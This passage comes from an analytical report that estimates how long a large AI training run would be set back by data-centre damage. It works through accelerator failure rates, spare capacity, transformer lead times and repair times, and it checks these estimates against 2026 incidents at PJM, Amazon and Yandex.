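The normal replacement rate for accelerators is better documented, and it gives a lower limit for the estimate because some chips would have failed anyway. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 608 H100s over 146 days and 448 A100s, the previous generation, over 895 days, all in Delta, a system at the University of Illinois.

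Delta's operators replaced two of its H100s because of memory errors and four of its A100s because they no longer started. That is about 0.8% of the H100s and 0.4% of the A100s a year. At these rates, the reference run would lose between 90 and 200 accelerators over its 90 days even without an incident. Because the H100 rate is based on only two replacements, the true rate could easily be three times as high or several times lower. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a training run, with average utilisation of 41% for the H100s and 51% for the A100s.

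Heavier use probably raises the rate at which GPUs need replacing. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) compared two Meta clusters that had the same design and together held 24,000 A100s. Over 11 months, engineers swapped GPUs in one cluster at about three times the rate of the other. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that its workloads taxed the chips more. A replacement rate taken from one cluster can therefore be off by a factor of three for another, even when both have the same owner and type of chip.

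Other published failure rates are much higher, mostly because they count something other than dead chips. The two Meta clusters had 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days, which would mean 81 and 29 failures a day on the 12,500 servers of the reference run. These rates count failures that stopped a job, and many of those were in the network or the file system. On Delta, the H100s recorded 1,821 serious errors, but operators replaced only two of the chips. Nearly all the errors were memory-access errors, which faulty software can also cause. Even a real memory fault often needs only a reset, although in one case the server was out of service for 19 hours before the reset was complete.

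*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month and notes that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The same caution applies to this figure, because it covers hardware failures in general and repaired machines return to work. If every failure were the permanent loss of an accelerator, the reference run would lose 6% to 15% of its accelerators in 90 days.

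New hardware can start out with a larger share of accelerators out of service. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators of a type still early in its life. On average, 86.3% of them were available in March 2025, the cluster's first month, and 98.3% were by early August. At such a young site, more than a tenth of the accelerators may already be out of service the day before an incident. An estimate of attrition should exclude these, which requires a record of which accelerators worked beforehand.

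Heat causes hardly any of the interruptions in ordinary training. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 155, the largest share, while cooling and thermal parts caused three. Working cooling keeps the chips well within their temperature limits, so these counts are of little use for estimating damage at a site that has lost cooling.

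### Heat and shortened life

A chip can survive an incident and still die sooner than it otherwise would have. Several of the slow processes that wear out a chip, such as the movement of metal atoms in its wiring, run faster at higher temperatures. Engineers usually estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius first applied to the speed of chemical reactions:

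**A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]**

*A* is how many times faster the chip ages at the higher temperature *T*₂ than at its normal temperature *T*₁. Both temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *E*, the activation energy, measures how strongly the rate of an aging process depends on temperature. It differs between processes, and 0.7 electronvolts is a common default for chips.

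Suppose a chip normally runs at 70 °C and spends an hour at 90 °C. Then *E*/*k* is about 8,120, the difference between the two fractions is about 0.00016, and *A* comes to 3.7. The hour ages the chip by 3.7 hours, which shortens its life by 2.7 hours. The chip would have to stay at 90 °C for about a week to lose 1% of a five-year life. With an activation energy of 0.5 or 1.0 electronvolts, *A* would be 2.5 or 6.4, which does not change the conclusion.

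An hour at 90 °C across the whole reference run would bring forward 2.7 hours' worth of ordinary failures. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, that is a quarter of one chip out of 100,000. Shortened life can matter to whoever owns the chips later, but it adds almost nothing to the setback.

The equation applies only to slow ageing at a steady temperature. It can't predict sudden failure from extreme heat, which involves other processes. It also leaves out repeated heating and cooling, which strains the joints between materials in a server because they expand and shrink by different amounts. Cui and colleagues mention such cycles as one cause of contact failures that make a GPU unreachable. They recorded ten errors of this type on the A100s and none on the H100s. A site-wide stop puts every chip through one more cycle. Sound joints should tolerate that, but a few weak ones may fail at the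 restart.

The equation also doesn't cover voltage disturbances or water. A surge can destroy a component instantly at any temperature. Leaking coolant and water from firefighting can cause short circuits or corrosion. Firefighting water added to the damage at Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026, according to CRN. Either voltage disturbances or water could destroy far more accelerators than overheating would with a working shutdown, and the field studies don't give a rate for either.

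### Power swings and the wear on supporting plant

Training also puts electrical stress on a site every day, because the power draw swings whenever the accelerators start or stop computing together. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg article based on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, reports that these swings make batteries, generators and cooling units malfunction or wear out much sooner than their owners expected. Some of the batteries used to smooth the swings lasted only months or even weeks before operators had to replace them.

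The report covers supporting equipment in ordinary operation. It suggests that outages may be more frequent than designers assumed, and that a developer should test its batteries before relying on them for a last-moment checkpoint. Its only mention of accelerator damage is a remark by Jennifer Scanlon, the head of the testing company UL Solutions, that worn devices can cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors, and that these could damage AI chips. She gives no example of such damage.

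Data centres are supposed to run around the clock, but Malik reports, citing a person involved in financing them, that some achieve "uptime closer to 80%". If that were true of the reference site, 90 days of training would take about 112 days, and the delay of about 22 days would be longer than many acts of sabotage would cause. The figure is a weak basis for any estimate, because Malik does not name the person or the sites, and it is unclear what counts as downtime. Even if the figure is right, the other 20% would be time when working chips sit idle, so it should not be counted as attrition.

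### A range for the reference case

There is so little direct evidence that a single best estimate would look more certain than it is. A more useful approach is to consider several numbers of damaged accelerators, each about ten times the last, note the support for each, and find where the setback changes.

| Attrition | Dead accelerators | Shortfall after using 2,000 spares | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
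| 0.1% | 100 | none | Delta's ordinary replacement rates over 90 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | none | judgement, compatible with Amazon's "small number" |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | weak: heat has damaged parts of data centres, but without a published count |
| 50% | 50,000 | 48,000 | none, stress test only |

The lowest value fits an incident in which the protection works and the restart only exposes chips that were about to fail. The reference case uses 1%, for an incident with some damage. That is more than a year's worth of H100 replacements on Delta, all at once. Ten percent is a reasonable pessimistic value, but it would require the protection to fail in a substantial part of the site, and no known incident confirms it. Fifty percent is included only to show the result if half the site is lost.

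If 1% of the accelerators are damaged, the spares cover the loss. At 10%, the run continues at about 92% of normal speed, and if no replacements arrived in the remaining 30 days, the model would be 2.6 days late from this cause alone. At 50%, the speed falls to 52% and the delay grows to about 28 days. Both delay estimates assume that all the spares survive, and faster repairs would reduce them.

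They also assume that the dead chips are close together, as they probably would be if one part of a hall overheated. Scattered failures do more harm at first. If 1% of the chips died at random, about 7.7% of the eight-chip servers would contain at least one of them. Unless those servers could run with a chip missing, 7,700 accelerators would be out of use, nearly four times the stock of spares. Engineers could recover most of them by moving working parts into fewer servers, but that takes time.

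After a real incident, a developer can narrow the range within hours by testing a sample. If attrition is *a*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all work is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*an*), which falls to 5% when *an* equals 3. So if 300 chips all pass, attrition is below 1% with 95% confidence, and if 3,000 pass, it is below 0.1%. The sample has to include chips from every hall and cooling loop, with no more than one from each server. Engineers will restart the least affected part of the site first, and 3,000 working chips from there would be very weak evidence about the rest.

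## Estimating repair time from spares and supply

The setback from a damaging incident depends on how soon the developer can replace the damaged parts or work around them. This is easier for accelerators, because one can replace another of the same type and a run can continue without some of them. It is harder for electrical and cooling equipment, because a new transformer can take ten times as long to arrive as the reference run was planned to last.

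### Spares for steady failures and for sudden ones

Developers usually size their stock of spares for failures that come one at a time. Epoch AI gives an example with a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, where 20 servers fail every hour. If each takes a day to replace, an average of 20 × 24 = 480 servers, about 0.4% of the total, are missing at any moment. Failures come at random, so a buffer of 480 spares would be too small about half the time, but another 50 would cover 99% of these fluctuations.

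On the same assumptions, the reference run would lose two servers an hour and have 48 servers (384 accelerators) missing at any time. It has 2,000 spare accelerators, about five times that number. But 10% attrition would remove the equivalent of 1,250 servers and use up the spares immediately, since they are only enough to fill 250.

Epoch AI's method multiplies a failure rate by a replacement time, so it can't be used to work out how many spares to hold for a single large loss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system with the same limitation. ByteDance's engineers assume that machines fail independently, calculate how many are likely to fail together, and keep enough on standby to cover 99% of cases, which is four for 1,024 machines. But one failed network switch can take out 32 machines, eight times the standby pool. If failures were independent, the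 chance of losing 32 at once would be less than one in 10^30, so the engineers added the switch failure to their tests by hand, with an assumed probability of 1%. A loss of cooling in one hall would also take out many machines together, but on a larger scale.

A developer may have a second reserve in accelerators that are busy with other work. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a training job on 4,096 servers with two backup pools. The first holds 16 to 96 extra servers on standby. The second holds 200 to 400 servers that normally run other jobs but can be switched to the training job after 10 to 30 minutes. If both pools are empty, the job stalls until servers come back from repair. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe the clusters at Meta, where two of the three researchers work, but they show how much larger the second reserve can be than the first.

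At a site like Abilene, the reference run would fill only a quarter of the site. If the rest survived, the developer could take 8,000 accelerators from experiments or from serving customers and have the run back at full speed within hours of the restart. The borrowed chips would have to be the same type, on the same fast network and under the developer's control. The reference case assumes no borrowing, so it probably overstates the delay from dead accelerators for a developer with a large shared site.

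### Finishing the run on fewer accelerators

At 10% attrition, the run is 8,000 accelerators short even with the spares in use, so the last 30 days of work take 30 / 0.92 = 32.6 days if no replacements arrive. At 50%, only 52,000 accelerators remain and the same work takes 30 / 0.52 = 57.7 days. If the spares were lost at the same rate as the rest, the work would take about a day longer at 50% attrition and hardly any longer at 10%.

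These figures assume that engineers can rearrange the run on fewer chips, and that speed falls only in proportion to the loss. Google routinely rearranges runs this way after small losses. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that when a "slice" of TPU chips fails, the software pauses for tens of seconds and then continues on the remaining slices, at about 97% of full speed, until the slice recovers. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and about half of the remaining time went on rare cases in which the rearrangement failed.

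After larger losses, training speed depends heavily on how the software redistributes the work. *ElasWave* (2025) compares several methods after the loss of one, two or three servers. The worst drops every complete copy of the model that has lost a server, which leaves healthy chips idle. ElasWave's own method spreads the missing work over all the remaining servers. With one server gone, it was 60% faster than the worst method, and in every test it scored at least 0.89 on a measure of how closely speed follows the remaining hardware. If the reference run reached only 89% of the ideal speed, the last 30 days at 10% attrition would take 36.6 days instead of 32.6. The tests used small clusters and removed at most three servers, so the results may not hold for the loss of a thousand.

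With the replicas that Salpekar and colleagues tested at Meta, the run would lose capacity one whole replica at a time. If the reference run had 12 replicas, each would have about 8,333 accelerators. The 92,000 accelerators still working at 10% attrition could fill 11 replicas, and the remaining work would take 32.7 days, almost the same as before. The 52,000 still working at 50% could fill only six. Training would run at half speed and need 60 days, leaving 2,000 working accelerators unused. Running with fewer replicas also changes how much text the model learns from at each step. In small-scale tests, Salpekar and colleagues found that this made training more erratic, and that a square-root adjustment to the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move per step, evened it out.

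If replacements do arrive, the run loses time only until then:

| Replacements arrive after | Delay at 10% attrition | Delay at 50% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.6 days | 3.4 days |
| 14 days | 1.1 days | 6.7 days |
| 30 days | 2.4 days | 14.4 days |
| never | 2.6 days | 27.7 days |

At 10%, the delay is under three days whatever the supplier does, so a developer gains little by paying for urgent delivery. At 50%, getting the replacements two weeks earlier could save up to 6.7 days.

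The table assumes that all the replacement servers start running on the same day, but technicians need time to install them. The reference site's staff normally handle about 48 failed servers a day. Suppose they could handle another 48 a day and the parts were already on site. Replacing the 1,000 servers still missing at 10% attrition would then take three weeks. The run's speed would climb gradually from 92% to 100%, and the delay would be about 0.8 days. Replacing the 6,000 servers missing at 50% attrition would take 125 days, so the run would finish long before the repairs, after about 49 days instead of 30. At 50% attrition, bringing in technicians from other sites could therefore matter more than finding chips.

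### How long new plant takes to arrive

Power transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from the grid to large users. Switchgear routes power and isolates faults. In 2020 a buyer could still get a transformer within months, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one US factory quoted five years.

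The average lead times that most articles quote come from a survey of the second quarter of 2025 by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The firm's *Making the connection* (2025) gives 128 weeks for power transformers, ten weeks less than in the previous quarter, and 44 weeks for switchgear. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, adds 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid. The survey groups transformers by type, not voltage, so 128 weeks is an average over units of very different sizes.

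Articles from 2026 still repeat these averages. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, quotes them in a review of utility costs from after May 2026, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the current average near 128 weeks. Other figures from 2026 are ranges or maximums:

- The head of Hitachi Energy, the largest maker of transformers, spoke of waits of up to 40 months for large units in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).
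- Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, reports a Wood Mackenzie estimate of 18 to 36 months for data-centre electrical equipment.
- Analysts at PwC, whom pv magazine cites, give up to four years for high-capacity transformers.
- The Next Web gives three to five years for the biggest transformers, and notes that some suppliers of switchgear have almost nothing left to sell before 2029.
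- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

Rystad's figures are lower partly because they are minimums, and they are also split by transformer size. According to Power Peak Digest, the 12-month figure applies to transformers above 20 MVA (a unit of capacity close to the megawatt) and the 24-month figure to those of 100 MVA or more, in Europe and North America. A site for the reference run would need about 250 to 290 MW in total, so its transformers could fall into either class, depending on how many share the load.

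Waits for new transformers may have stopped growing. Rystad found that lead times and prices have largely leveled off over the past year, according to Power Peak Digest, and it expects factories with nearly 200,000 MVA of new capacity (annual or total) to open in 2026. Some of the largest US projects are due later, including a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina in early 2027 and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia by 2028, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

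Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months once the customer had approved the drawings, and he blames the apparent shortage on buyers who deal only with familiar manufacturers. Tarver has an obvious interest in this argument, and POWER found it difficult to check. But The Next Web reports that some buyers order the same capacity from several suppliers at once, which makes the queue look longer than it is.

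None of these surveys covers chillers, pumps or cooling towers, so an estimate for a damaged cooling system needs quotes from the suppliers.

### Why a repair can take less time than a delivery

Repair time runs from the damage until the site can do its work again, while lead time ends when a new unit arrives. Repair can take longer than delivery because workers must inspect the damage, remove the old unit, and install and test the new one. It usually takes less time, though, because the operator has other ways to restore the function.

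The cheapest way to restore capacity is to use redundant units already on site. Many sites have more power and cooling units than they need at any one time. If the surviving units can carry the full load, the outage lasts only as long as inspection and switching take. If they can carry part of it, the developer can run part of the machine. Temporary generators and rented chillers can also cover part of the load, but covering all of it this way is much harder at this scale. Buying turbines would not save time, because GE Vernova's backlog reached 100 GW in early 2026, according to The Next Web.

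Operators can also use a spare. *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, a 2023 study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists several voluntary programs through which utilities share spare grid equipment, and describes mobile substations. But a spare has to match the equipment it replaces, and GAO names the lack of standardization as one obstacle to a federal stock of transformers.

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners held a drill with an emergency transformer they had developed, which travels in separate parts. The crew took apart three 200-MVA units, moved them 900 miles by road, reassembled them and switched them on, according to T&D World's *Ready to Roll*. DHS S&T's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* reports that this took less than six days, compared with two months or more by conventional methods. The crew knew the date in advance and had purpose-built equipment,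 so six days is close to the best possible result. Two months is a better guide for an ordinary site, which suggests that even an operator with a suitable spare could face a long outage.

Damaged transformers can often be repaired. The war in Ukraine has reportedly destroyed 7,000 transformers, and the head of Hitachi Energy told S&P Global that Ukrainians are "quite good at repairing and producing their own", but he gave no repair times. pv magazine reports that developers in the United States are refurbishing older equipment while they wait for new units.

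A large AI developer can also take replacement equipment from its own construction projects. Companies now reserve factory slots long before they need the equipment, sometimes before they have chosen a site. A developer with several sites under construction may therefore have a suitable unit in storage or due within weeks. It can send that unit to the damaged site, but doing so delays the new one.

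The US government can move an order up the queue under the Defense Production Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that Title I of the act lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before others, while Title III funds new production. In March 2026, an executive order gave the Department of Energy authority under Title I over contract allocation for energy needs. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) uses Title III to declare transformers, substations and high-voltage circuit breakers essential to national defense and authorize purchases and financial support. Only Title I would help a site that is already damaged, and a private developer might not qualify.

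Priority can remove the queue but not the time it takes to build a transformer. Before the shortage, buyers waited only months, so most of today's lead time must be queueing. A new unit with top priority would still take months, and moving and installing it would take more time.

### An estimate of six months to a year

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on how the United States could secure a government-backed AI project, gives a direct estimate of repair time for an AI data centre. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators and asked its security lead how long the site would take to come back online after a strike that destroyed a key component. The security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." The rest of the reply is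 redacted in the published report.

The estimate has some value because it comes from someone who worked at the site and knew the layout, but it is one person's answer about one facility. The security lead was predicting the repair time, and phrased the longer figure as a question. A security lead may also know less about spares and delivery dates than the engineers who order them. Harris and Harris nevertheless describe the facility as out of commission for over six months, treating a rough guess as a finding. They add that special authorities could considerably reduce the wait for key components.

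The term "back online" is also ambiguous. If it meant full capacity, the site might have been able to run part of a training job much sooner.

A written recovery plan that listed the spares and suppliers' delivery dates would be much stronger evidence. So would similar answers from engineers at several other sites who had not heard the first answer, or a real outage of that length. The estimate would look too high if the operator had a matching spare, if the undamaged part of the site could run on its own, or if a drill completed the replacement in weeks. Until such evidence exists, six months to a year is reasonable as the pessimistic end of a range.

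### From a list of damage to a range

An operator can turn all this into an estimate in five steps:

1. List everything the run needs before it can resume: electricity, cooling, network, storage and accelerators. Mark what no longer works.
2. For each damaged item, list the ways to restore its function, such as a surviving unit, a spare, a repair, a diverted unit, temporary equipment or a new order. Include transport, installation and testing in each time.
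3. Take the quickest way that is realistic for each item. An item that the site can do without drops off the list.
4. Find the slowest item that remains. If the repairs can go on side by side, it sets the length of the outage. If they need the same crew, or one has to wait for another, add their times.
5. Repeat the estimate with favourable and unfavourable assumptions, and give the range.

Suppose restoring the cooling takes two weeks, getting a spare transformer takes two months and replacing 8,000 accelerators takes six weeks. The outage lasts two months, and the accelerators are in place by then, so the 10% attrition doesn't lengthen it. Adding the delays for power and accelerators together would count some of the time twice.

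Using average repair times in step four can underestimate the outage. If two repairs are each equally likely to take 40 or 80 days, each takes 60 days on average. But the site needs both, and the chance that at least one takes 80 days is three in four, so the expected outage is 70 days. The effect grows with the number of items on the list.

| Quickest way to restore the slowest item | Outage | Support |
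|---|---|---|
| Surviving units carry the full load | hours to days | judgement |
| Matching spare, with a prepared crew | about a week | the 2012 drill |
| Matching spare, by conventional methods | two months or more | Department of Homeland Security |
| Repair or refurbished unit | weeks to six months | judgement |
| New unit with priority | six months to a year | judgement, from waits before the shortage |
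| New unit in the ordinary queue | one to four years | surveys and suppliers, 2025 and 2026 |

For damage that the surviving plant can't cover, the reference case uses a repair time of two months, with a range from one week to one year. The upper end matches the longer of the security lead's two figures. The seven hours for rollback and restart are negligible next to a repair this long. The range is wide because repair time depends mostly on whether a suitable spare exists, which an operator can settle before any sabotage occurs.

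The run need not stand still for the whole two months if part of the power comes back earlier. If the site can run at a fraction *f* of normal speed from day *t*₁ and at full speed from day *t*₂, the time lost is

***t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (1 − *f*)**

as long as the run has not finished before *t*₂. With half the power back after 10 days and the rest after 60, the reference run loses 10 + 50 × 0.5 = 35 days instead of 60. If temporary equipment could support half the machine from day 10 and the permanent repair never came, the remaining work would take 60 days and the model would be 40 days late. Over a repair of a year, early access to half the normal power would therefore save the developer almost eleven months.

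## Checking the estimate against real outages

The reference case's repair time of two months, with a range from one week to one year, is based on little evidence. Two wars and two accidents disrupted data centres in 2026, and these disruptions provide a rough check on the estimate.

| Incident | Cause | Damage | Time to restore | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM grid, eastern United States, July | power line fault | none reported | grid steady after more than 10 minutes | none reported |
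| Amazon, Virginia, May | cooling failure | "a small number" of virtual machines and disks still impaired at the end | 21 hours for the cooling | no total published |
| Yandex, three sites in Russia, October | drone strikes and fire | two sites shut down, parts of a third disabled | three weeks for the main services, unknown for the buildings | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Amazon, United Arab Emirates, March | drone strikes | structure, power, water | not restored by mid-September | everything held only in one of three zones |
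| Amazon, Bahrain, March and April | drone strike nearby, second disruption in April | several zones | not restored, next update due in early 2027 | everything held only in that region |

Little or nothing broke in the PJM and Virginia incidents, so they fall in or near the mildest grade. The Gulf strikes fall in the most serious grade, long-term loss of the site. Yandex is harder to place because its services came back within weeks but its buildings may not have.

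The table doesn't show how long an ordinary repair takes. Cooling in Virginia returned within a day, and the published accounts of the war damage don't mention any struck building that has returned to full operation. The two-month figure therefore still depends on the Department of Homeland Security's statement about replacing conventional transformers.

### Disturbances without lasting damage

PJM Interconnection runs the largest power grid in the United States. The grid covers Northern Virginia, which has the densest concentration of data centres in the world. In July 2026 a power line failed near Washington, the voltage dipped, and data centres across the area switched to backup power almost at once.

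Сизов (2026), in *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*, describes the sequence of events using PJM's data. About 3.1 GW of demand left the grid in roughly 30 seconds, equal to the demand of eleven sites of the size the reference run needs. The electricity surplus peaked at 3.49 GW, and the grid took another 11 minutes to settle, compared with the usual few seconds after a line fault. Reuters, which the article cites, put the lost demand at about 3% of PJM's total. Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout. In a similar event in 2024, 60 data centres dropped 1.5 GW, about half as much.

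The 3.1 GW drop in grid demand doesn't measure lost computing, because demand disappears from the grid whether the servers stop or keep running on batteries and generators. If a site's backup supply carried both the servers and the cooling, a training run there would have lost nothing. If the run stopped, the reference case adds one to four hours for bringing the plant back and seven for rollback and restart, so a disturbance of about ten minutes would delay the model by eight to eleven hours.

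Some operators are trying to keep grid disturbances from interrupting their computing. ON.Energy, a start-up, sells a battery system that sits between the grid and a whole campus, including its chillers, and is installing 3 GW of it at four campuses. The company's technical director told TechCrunch that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, will require large users to stay connected through short disturbances. He has a commercial interest in such a rule, but it would also make accidental stops rarer.

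The overheating at Amazon's Virginia site in May 2026 is the better test of the setback calculation, because it is known that the cooling took 21 hours to restore. If the reference run had been at that site and had stopped for all of that time, the model would have been 28 hours late and the developer would have lost 2.8 million accelerator-hours. Spares would probably have covered the few machines that did not recover. The calculation holds up, but the six-hour outage in the earlier example looks short for a cooling failure. Until more operators publish their restoration times, it is safer to assume a one-day outage.

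Accidents are also becoming more common. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* bases its count on the Energy Incident Register. Each site has not necessarily become twice as dangerous, since companies have opened many new data centres in the same period and may also report more incidents. The count can help estimate how often a run will stop, but not how far each stop sets it back.

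### Amazon's regions in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, divides its data centres into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more buildings with their own power and cooling, so a fault in one zone should leave the others running. Iranian strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged two Amazon buildings in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military as the reason.

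Amazon listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. These repairs mostly have to happen one after another, because engineers have to make a building safe before electricians can work in it, and wet equipment has to dry before anyone can test it.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and Amazon forecast that restoration would take several more months. Counted from 1 March, the two-month repair in the reference case would have ended on 30 April.

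On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon acknowledged in two announcements that some of the data was permanently lost (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In Bahrain, Amazon could not restore anything stored only in that region, because the damage spanned several zones, more than the redundancy was designed to withstand. In the Emirates, the loss was confined to one of three zones, and work continued on the other two and on equipment shared by the whole region. Amazon said it would provide updates on the Emirates "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027.

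Amazon's September announcements concern "resources and data hosted exclusively" in the affected places, although the headline of Haranas's article refers to data centres that Amazon cannot restore. Amazon wrote off the data and said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the Emirates. A developer would also need to distinguish lost data from damaged infrastructure, because only lost data adds to the rollback loss.

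If Bahrain stays offline until the promised update, the outage will have lasted about nine months, counting from April, and the update may not include a reopening date. The security lead's guess of six months to a year fits the Gulf outages so far, but Amazon had several buildings damaged in a war, so the match is only weak support for the guess. One year is too low an upper limit for a site under continuing attack, and a developer there should plan for long-term loss from the first day.

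According to Haranas, most of Amazon's customers re-established their operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. Some storage evidently kept working for a time after the first strikes. A developer in that position should copy the latest checkpoint out of the facility before attempting any repairs, because the next failure may cut off access, as it did in Bahrain.

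### Yandex's data centres in Russia

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, sells cloud services and trains its own language models. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of its six data centres. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and that several modules in Kaluga stopped working. On 12 October the cloud platform was still in emergency mode, and Yandex was limiting how much capacity customers could add.

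"Recovery" has meant several things since then, each on its own timetable:

- The key functions of all services were back by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).
- On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of cloud customers' data. It could not restore the other 2.84%, as Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports.
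- Access to files on Yandex Disk, the company's storage service for the public, reached 99.55% on 19 November, by the figure in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026).
- On 2 December, eight weeks after the first strike, it stood at 99.99%, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

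Yandex restored services largely by running them elsewhere, so none of these dates marks the end of the outage at the struck sites. It arranged with three rival cloud companies to speed up the transfer of affected customers, and it has been spreading its own platform across new locations in the Russian regions. The three weeks therefore measure how fast Yandex could move services, not how long the repairs took.

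Estimates for replacing the equipment are much longer. A source in the IT industry told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take as long as six months, and The Insider adds that market participants thought it nearly impossible to buy servers in large numbers before the end of the year. Meduza later summarised the same Kommersant report as experts' estimates of "about six months", although the figure was one source's upper limit. It is also for deliveries, so installation and building repairs could add to it.

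The lost 2.84% could come to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's calculation from Yandex's 2025 figures. Yandex attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backup for new virtual machines unless the customer declines it, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

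For a training run, even a loss of 2.84% could be serious. A checkpoint is split into many pieces across many drives, and resuming the run requires all of them. Suppose it has 100 pieces, and each independently has a 97.16% chance of surviving. The chance that the whole checkpoint survives is 0.9716 to the power of 100, or about 6%. Real storage systems do better, because they keep extra copies within the site and because damage tends to hit neighbouring drives together. Still, a developer can't conclude from a 97% recovery rate that its checkpoint is probably safe.

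The setback sum leaves out delays in regaining access to stored data, such as the slow return of Yandex Disk. Yandex stressed in November that a file users could not yet open was not necessarily lost. A checkpoint in a damaged building could likewise be intact but out of reach for weeks while engineers recover the drives. The developer would then have to wait for it or restart from an older copy. In the reference case, assuming the accelerators are ready in the meantime, waiting two weeks for the latest checkpoint makes sense only if the best available copy is more than two weeks older.

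### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

The Yandex strikes are also rare, though uncertain, evidence about attrition, because all three of the company's supercomputers were at the struck sites, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), the machines were built with NVIDIA A100 chips and used to train YandexGPT, the company's language model.

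A week after the first strike, four computing specialists told the science outlet T-invariant they were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza republished the article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit boards that the flames never reached, and combustion products corrode connectors. According to the article, cleaning could take months and replacing damaged NVIDIA chips could take years.

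Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that none of its three supercomputers had been damaged and that it had moved them out and was setting them up at new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). The company had good reason to reassure its customers and investors, and it published no test results. But the specialists were judging from outside, and a company would be unlikely to move and reinstall machines it knew were ruined.

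If Yandex is right, two sites shut down completely after drone strikes but the accelerators survived. That would favour the reference case's 1% over the pessimistic 10%. But a machine can pass its first tests and still fail later from corrosion, so a statement made 18 days after the first strike is too early to be conclusive. Failure counts from the machines' first months at the new sites would be far better evidence.

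In the Gulf, Amazon's early forecast, made in April, of several months was too optimistic about the data and about Bahrain. Specialists in Russia made the opposite mistake in October and were too pessimistic about the supercomputers, at least by Yandex's account. Yandex had declined to give a timetable in the first days. Any estimate needs a wide range until engineers have inspected the site.

### How far these cases apply to a training site

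A cloud region runs many separate jobs, and each can move as soon as there is room elsewhere. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers by mid-2026, and their work could be moved in small pieces. The reference run needs 100,000 accelerators working in step, so it can't use a few hundred free machines at each of several companies. Cloud recovery times therefore underestimate how long a training outage would last. Cloud outages overstate the difficulty of recovering data, however, because a cloud company has to recover millions of unrelated files, while a training run can resume from one complete checkpoint and the training text.

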